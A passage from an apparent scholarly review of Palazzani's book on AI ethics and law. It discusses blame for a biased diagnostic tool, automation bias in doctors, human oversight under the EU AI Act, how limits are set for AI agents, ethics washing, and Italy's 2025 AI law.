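| **Hospital** | The overall error rate and the few minutes its doctors have per patient, but not the error rate for women | Ask for separate rates, test the software on its own past cases, or give doctors more time |
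| **Doctor** | The symptoms, the medical history and the score, but not how the software weighed them | Order an electrocardiogram and a blood test, or keep the patient under observation |

The designer knew most about the fault and could have corrected it for every patient. The hospital would have known about it if it had asked. The doctor knew more about the patient than the others did, but less about the software. If the symptoms alone called for an electrocardiogram, she is at fault for skipping it, whatever the score was. If a careful colleague without the software would also have sent the patient home, most of the blame lies with the designer and the hospital.

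The public is still likely to direct its anger at the doctor, because her name is on the discharge form. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. A rule that the doctor always decides can make this worse, because it lets the designer and the hospital blame her for signing even when she could not have noticed the error. Palazzani's idea of shared responsibility is fairer, if each person's share depends on what they knew or should have found out.

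The designer may instead have used balanced records, the hospital may have tested the software, and the doctor may have ordered every reasonable examination, yet a rare condition misled them all. This kind of medical misfortune existed long before computers, and insurance can compensate the patient without anyone being found at fault. The case is harder when the software changes after the hospital has tested it, and the committees asked for continued monitoring for this reason. If nobody monitored the software, somebody decided not to or never assigned the job, and that person is responsible in the ordinary way. This probably resolves many apparent gaps in responsibility.

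### Human control in practice

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output even when they have reason to doubt it. Palazzani warns of a "sheep effect", in which the machine effectively makes the decision and a person's approval is only a formality.

In 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested for automation bias in a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI answers critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy, against 84.9% for those who saw unaltered suggestions. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

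These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If the whole loss came from the three with errors, accuracy on those fell by about 23 points. The trial was small, and doctors reading a written case cannot examine the patient or ask a colleague, so the effect in a real hospital may be smaller or larger. The trial also had no untrained group, so the training may have helped. But a large effect remained despite the training, which is a problem for anyone who relies mainly on it, as the committees did.

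Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which the Union adopted in 2024, turns human control into a legal requirement for high-risk systems. These include many medical devices that use AI and software that scores people's creditworthiness. Developers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

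- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop it safely.

For most systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

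This requires much more than a signature, and it rightly puts the first duty on the developer. Its weak point is the item on automation bias. The doctors in Pakistan had learned to evaluate AI critically and still followed wrong suggestions. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that a supervisor must catch, so a hospital could meet every requirement with doctors who almost never disagree with the software. A better test would be to occasionally insert cases with known errors, as airports insert images of weapons into luggage scans, and count how many the doctors find. The hospital could also ask doctors to record their own diagnosis before they see the software's.

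Such checks suit a system that makes one recommendation and then waits. AI agents now carry out long tasks alone and often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. An agent may take thousands of steps, and checking them all might be as much work for a supervisor as doing the task herself. In 2020 the committees described AI as an accessory to human decisions and thought it still unrealistic that machines would escape human control. Palazzani (2025), in *For a 'good' governance of AI*, again asked that AI support human decisions without replacing them. But starting an agent means handing over hundreds of small decisions, which is the reason for using one.

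People can still control an AI agent, but mostly before it starts work and after it finishes. A hospital might let an agent reorganise 400 appointments overnight when a surgeon falls ill. The manager won't read every step, but she can forbid the agent to cancel cancer treatment, require a person's approval for any delay of more than a week, and keep the old timetable so that staff can restore it in the morning. If she sets no such limits and a patient misses chemotherapy, she is responsible even though she never saw the decision, because she chose what the agent could do without approval.

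## From ethics to regulation, and the book's reception in Italy

A hospital manager deciding what an AI agent may do overnight will probably look for a rule first, but often there is none, or only one that legislators wrote for older machines. Such gaps are partly why AI is an "ethical challenge to law", in the words of the book's subtitle. The publisher's description of *Tecnologie dell'informazione e intelligenza artificiale. Sfide etiche al diritto* does not explain the "paths of governance" it calls for, and adds only that the main national and international institutions are discussing the same subjects.

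In 2025, Palazzani published two articles on the regulation of AI. In one, which appeared in the *BioLaw Journal* in June, she defined governance as the process that settles who may decide about a technology, what they decide on, how and when they decide, and whom their decisions concern. The other, "Etica della regolazione dell'intelligenza artificiale", appeared in the *Rivista di filosofia del diritto*.

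### Why law lags behind

Palazzani draws her evidence for what she calls "law lag" from bioethics. After more than fifty years of debate, laws on the beginning and end of life still differ between countries, so patients travel to wherever a treatment is legal. Some laws are so ambiguous that courts read them differently, and others are obsolete. She sees rules that cover at least a whole continent in only a few fields, such as clinical trials and transplants.

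Obsolescence is the only one of these faults that is really a lag. The EU's AI Act is a better example of it than Italy's ban on fertility treatment with donated eggs. When the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, the draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and legislators had to add a chapter on such models before they adopted the Act in 2024. Italian couples went abroad for the fertility treatment until 2014, but faster legislation would not have helped them, because the Italian parliament had considered the treatment and rejected it.

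Stolzi (2022), in *Diritto e nuove tecnologie*, points out that the link between law and innovation is nothing new, and that today's technologies stand out mainly for reaching into every part of life. In her 2021 article on AI and health, Palazzani denied that AI operates in a "legal empty space", since laws on data protection, defective products, medical devices and discrimination already apply to it. A bank whose software refuses women loans because of their sex breaks the law with or without an AI Act. Detailed rules, such as how the bank must test the software, usually come late.

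### Ethics before and after a law

Ethicists can take part in design before there is a law, as Palazzani urged in her 2017 book, and imagine how people might use the technology. She recommends a "prudent" approach to uncertainty, in which regulators work out what information would show that a technology is safe enough and consider a moratorium or a ban if it falls short. They should not wait for complete evidence, which may never arrive, or allow everything in the meantime.

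European rules on medicines work roughly like this, but they also specify who must produce the evidence, which Palazzani does not. This can decide whether a product is sold. When studies are lacking, a companion chatbot for teenagers stays off the market if the company must show that it is safe, but stays on sale if the regulator must show that it is dangerous.

Once there is a law, ethics fills its gaps and guides its interpretation where the text is unclear or inconsistent. Ricci (2025), in *Il valore giuridico dei principi etici nella disciplina europea e nazionale*, finds that ethical principles likewise help to interpret, supplement and direct European and Italian AI rules. For example, a law may require "appropriate" human oversight of diagnostic software, and a guideline can explain what a radiologist should do when she disagrees with the software.

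A guideline of this kind needs more than ethics. In *Intelligenza artificiale, dignità della persona e responsabilità umana nella governance tecnologica*, Orrù (2026) gives law the role of setting thresholds and responsibilities, technical frameworks that of supplying the tools for implementation and control, and ethics that of questioning the aims of innovation and the power it creates. Palazzani wants specialists in all these fields to work together from the first phase of research, along with psychologists, economists and social scientists.

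She expects their discussions to converge on shared values, not to end in a compromise. This is optimistic, because she admits in the same article that ethical debate has failed to produce even a minimum consensus on some sensitive issues in bioethics. AI ethics has produced more agreement so far, at least in published documents. In the ethics chapter of *Il diritto digitale* by Palmirani, Sartor and colleagues (2026), Giorgio Bongiovanni and Claudio Novelli describe a 2020 Harvard review of 36 documents from companies, governments and international bodies. Common themes in the documents included privacy, accountability, safety, transparency, fairness and human control. But such general principles are easy to agree on, and people who all favour privacy and safety may still disagree about cameras in a psychiatric ward.

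### Participatory guidelines

Palazzani's main practical proposal is "participatory" guidelines. Ethicists and lawyers contribute principles and fundamental rights. Developers, doctors, patients and carers contribute their needs and experience through questionnaires, focus groups, interviews and public consultations. The guidelines then become part of professional training. Palazzani expects this method to fit abstract principles to real conditions and to make professionals and patients more willing to accept the guidelines. Sulmicelli (2025), in *PRO-AI in Healthcare*, proposes a protocol for drafting such guidelines and notes that they are not formally binding.

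Participation can reveal problems that experts miss. A nurse may know that a warning appears forty times per shift and that everyone dismisses it. But people do not have equal time to take part. A software company can pay someone to answer every consultation, while a patient who spends three days a week on dialysis may answer none. Acceptance is also a poor measure of quality, since patients can trust a bad system. Those who run a consultation should therefore publish which objections they received and what they changed in response.

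### The charge of ethics washing

Critics use the term "ethics washing" for ethical commitments that improve an organisation's image without changing what it does. Tafani (2023) makes a strong version of this charge in *L'etica come specchietto per le allodole*, describing AI ethics as a narrative that big technology companies finance, alongside ordinary lobbying, to prevent or at least postpone legal regulation. Bongiovanni and Novelli report a more radical criticism, that AI ethics cannot become an independent discipline while large companies directly or indirectly fund the research.

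The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019, illustrate the complaint about vagueness. They contain seven requirements, including privacy and fairness, but do not rank them. A company that would have to record people's ethnicity to test its software for bias can therefore use the guidelines to justify either collecting the data, on grounds of fairness, or not collecting it, on grounds of privacy.

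Soft instruments are also easy to abolish. Bongiovanni and Novelli cite President Biden's executive order on AI, which they classify as soft law without sanctions. President Trump revoked it within hours of taking office.

Palazzani does not discuss ethics washing by name, but her 2025 article suggests a reply. She warns that choosing not to regulate can lead to a "technological far-west". She thinks legislators should consider turning ethical principles into law where a technology seriously affects human rights, and she supports independent public bodies to monitor AI continuously. Tafani's charge therefore does not fit Palazzani's overall position, which is not a defence of self-regulation.

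In both 2021 and 2025, Palazzani recommended soft instruments because they are easier to revise and do not require a complete legal framework, "which may or may not eventually take place". A company that wants to avoid such a framework could cite this argument.

The history of the 2019 guidelines supports both sides. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group, complained that year that it had removed the draft's "red lines", the uses of AI that Europe should never permit, including the scoring of citizens by the state. The critics were right about the guidelines. But the Commission proposed binding legislation two years later, and the resulting AI Act restored the ban on social scoring. Fabris (2025) notes that the Act explicitly refers to the group's seven principles. In this case soft ethics did not prevent hard law and gave it some of its vocabulary.

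### The AI Act

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk, and each category has a rough counterpart in Palazzani's articles:

| Risk | Examples | Rule in the Act | Closest proposal by Palazzani |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unacceptable** | Social scoring; inferring emotions at work or school | Ban, in some cases with exceptions | Moratorium or ban on technologies that are not safe enough |
| **High** | Credit scoring; emergency triage | Duties on data quality, documentation and human oversight | Meaningful human control; checks on data and software |
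| **Limited** | Chatbots; deepfakes | Duty to inform people that they are dealing with AI | Right to know whether one is talking to a human or a machine |
| **Minimal** | Spam filters | No new duties beyond basic staff training; voluntary codes | Guidelines and public education |

In 2021, Palazzani defended the right to know, arguing that a patient who expects empathy and unknowingly talks to a machine suffers a kind of betrayal.

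She describes the Act as both hard and soft law, with binding bans on dangerous uses and flexible, procedural rules that leave room for discretion. This is misleading about high-risk systems, because the rules for them are binding and only the Act's voluntary codes are soft law. A rule that requires "appropriate" oversight is open to interpretation, but a company that breaks it risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

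Palazzani would leave triage to people, but the Act allows triage software that meets the conditions for high-risk systems. This approach is more workable in a crowded emergency department, where the alternative may be a tired nurse with two minutes per patient. Palazzani's concern still applies if the nurse no longer has time to question the software's ranking.

A deeper difference concerns which interests may be weighed against each other. Bongiovanni and Novelli call the ethics of the Act "proportionalist" because it permits a loss of privacy for the sake of public safety if the benefit is large enough. For Palazzani, no benefit can justify a violation of human dignity. The Act's bans come closest to her view, but some have exceptions. For instance, police may use live facial recognition in public to search for a kidnapped child. Palazzani could accept this, since she also allows limits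 on privacy for medical research, but she would then have to explain which interests dignity protects absolutely.

Other critics object to who does the weighing. Some users of high-risk systems, such as banks that score credit, must assess the impact on fundamental rights themselves. Bongiovanni and Novelli find this troubling because balancing rights is traditionally a task for courts. Di Ciommo (2023) made a related criticism of the draft Act, arguing that its focus on risk seemed to favour the market over the user. Palazzani's independent authorities would change little here unless they could reject a bank's assessment, not just advise on it.

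The bans have applied since February 2025 and the rules on general-purpose models since August 2025. Most duties for high-risk systems were originally due in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, partly because technical standards were not ready. Even after parliament has passed a law, then, a hospital may have to rely on older laws and guidelines until the new duties apply. This is the best practical argument for Palazzani's proposal.

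### Italy's AI law

Italy's Law 132 of 2025, in force since 10 October 2025, states that it adds no obligations for AI systems beyond those in the AI Act. According to Burelli's *Le definizioni nella legge italiana*, the law defines AI systems, data and AI models, and refers to the AI Act for other terms. In her introduction to a commentary on both laws, Marilisa D'Amico reads the Italian law as part of a development strategy.

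Several provisions resemble positions Palazzani has defended. Doctors keep the final decision on treatment, and patients have a right to know when AI is used. Judges alone decide how to interpret the law and assess evidence. Public and non-profit researchers may reuse health data stripped of direct identifiers without asking for consent again, which goes further than the broad consent Palazzani proposed. Much still depends on the government, which received twelve months to issue detailed decrees on matters such as training and the use of data to develop AI.

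None of this shows that the 2020 book influenced either law, because the same ideas were common among European lawyers and ethicists. In *Umanesimo digitale e sovranità regolatoria* (2025), Faini examines European and Italian AI rules together. A related article by Faini identifies a model that combines human oversight, explainability, attention to risk and legal protection from the design stage. Palazzani asks for most of the same things. If she influenced the AI Act, she more likely did so through her seat on the group that advises the Commission's president than through a book in Italian.

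### Reviews and citations

Web searches for the book's title turn up no reviews and no works that cite it. Such searches can easily miss a short notice in a law journal or a Catholic newspaper, so one may exist.

Bongiovanni and Novelli discuss many of the same topics in their chapter but do not cite Palazzani, relying heavily on the philosopher Luciano Floridi instead. A single chapter is little evidence of the book's reputation. Palazzani has published similar arguments in English in open-access journals, and some readers may cite those articles instead. The articles are not evidence of wider interest in the book, particularly as she sits on committees of both journals that published her work on regulation in 2025.

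Other books of hers did receive reviews. In 2016 Valeria Sala discussed her book on enhancement, and Federico Gustavo Pizzetti, of the University of Milan, reviewed the Consulta Scientifica del Cortile dei Gentili's 2023 volume on AI, which Palazzani edited with Cinzia Caporale. Pizzetti considers the volume a contribution of primary importance and summarises its nine parts without objecting to any of them, but he does not mention the 2020 book.

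Palazzani wrote the fourth part, which Pizzetti reads as a warning against transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits through technology. He singles out her rejection of attempts to merge body and machine, to separate the mind from the body, or to treat intelligent machines as human. One theme he finds throughout the volume is that AI's development is neither neutral nor inevitable, so political institutions can and should make responsible choices about it. This view is close to Palazzani's case for governance, but Pizzetti attributes it to all the contributors.

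### Use in teaching

Palazzani has directed LUMSA's research centre on bioethics and the digital transition since 2023, and her courses at the university include biolaw and a workshop on AI, ethics and law. The book would suit these courses, but no available reading list includes it.

The 2021 programme of Palazzani's LUMSA seminars, *Seminari su Intelligenza artificiale e diritto*, lists nine meetings. Their subjects, which include surveillance capitalism, informed consent and transhumanism, overlap with the book's. The 2025 programme, under the same title, lists five meetings, including one on predictive policing and one on democracy. Neither programme mentions the book.
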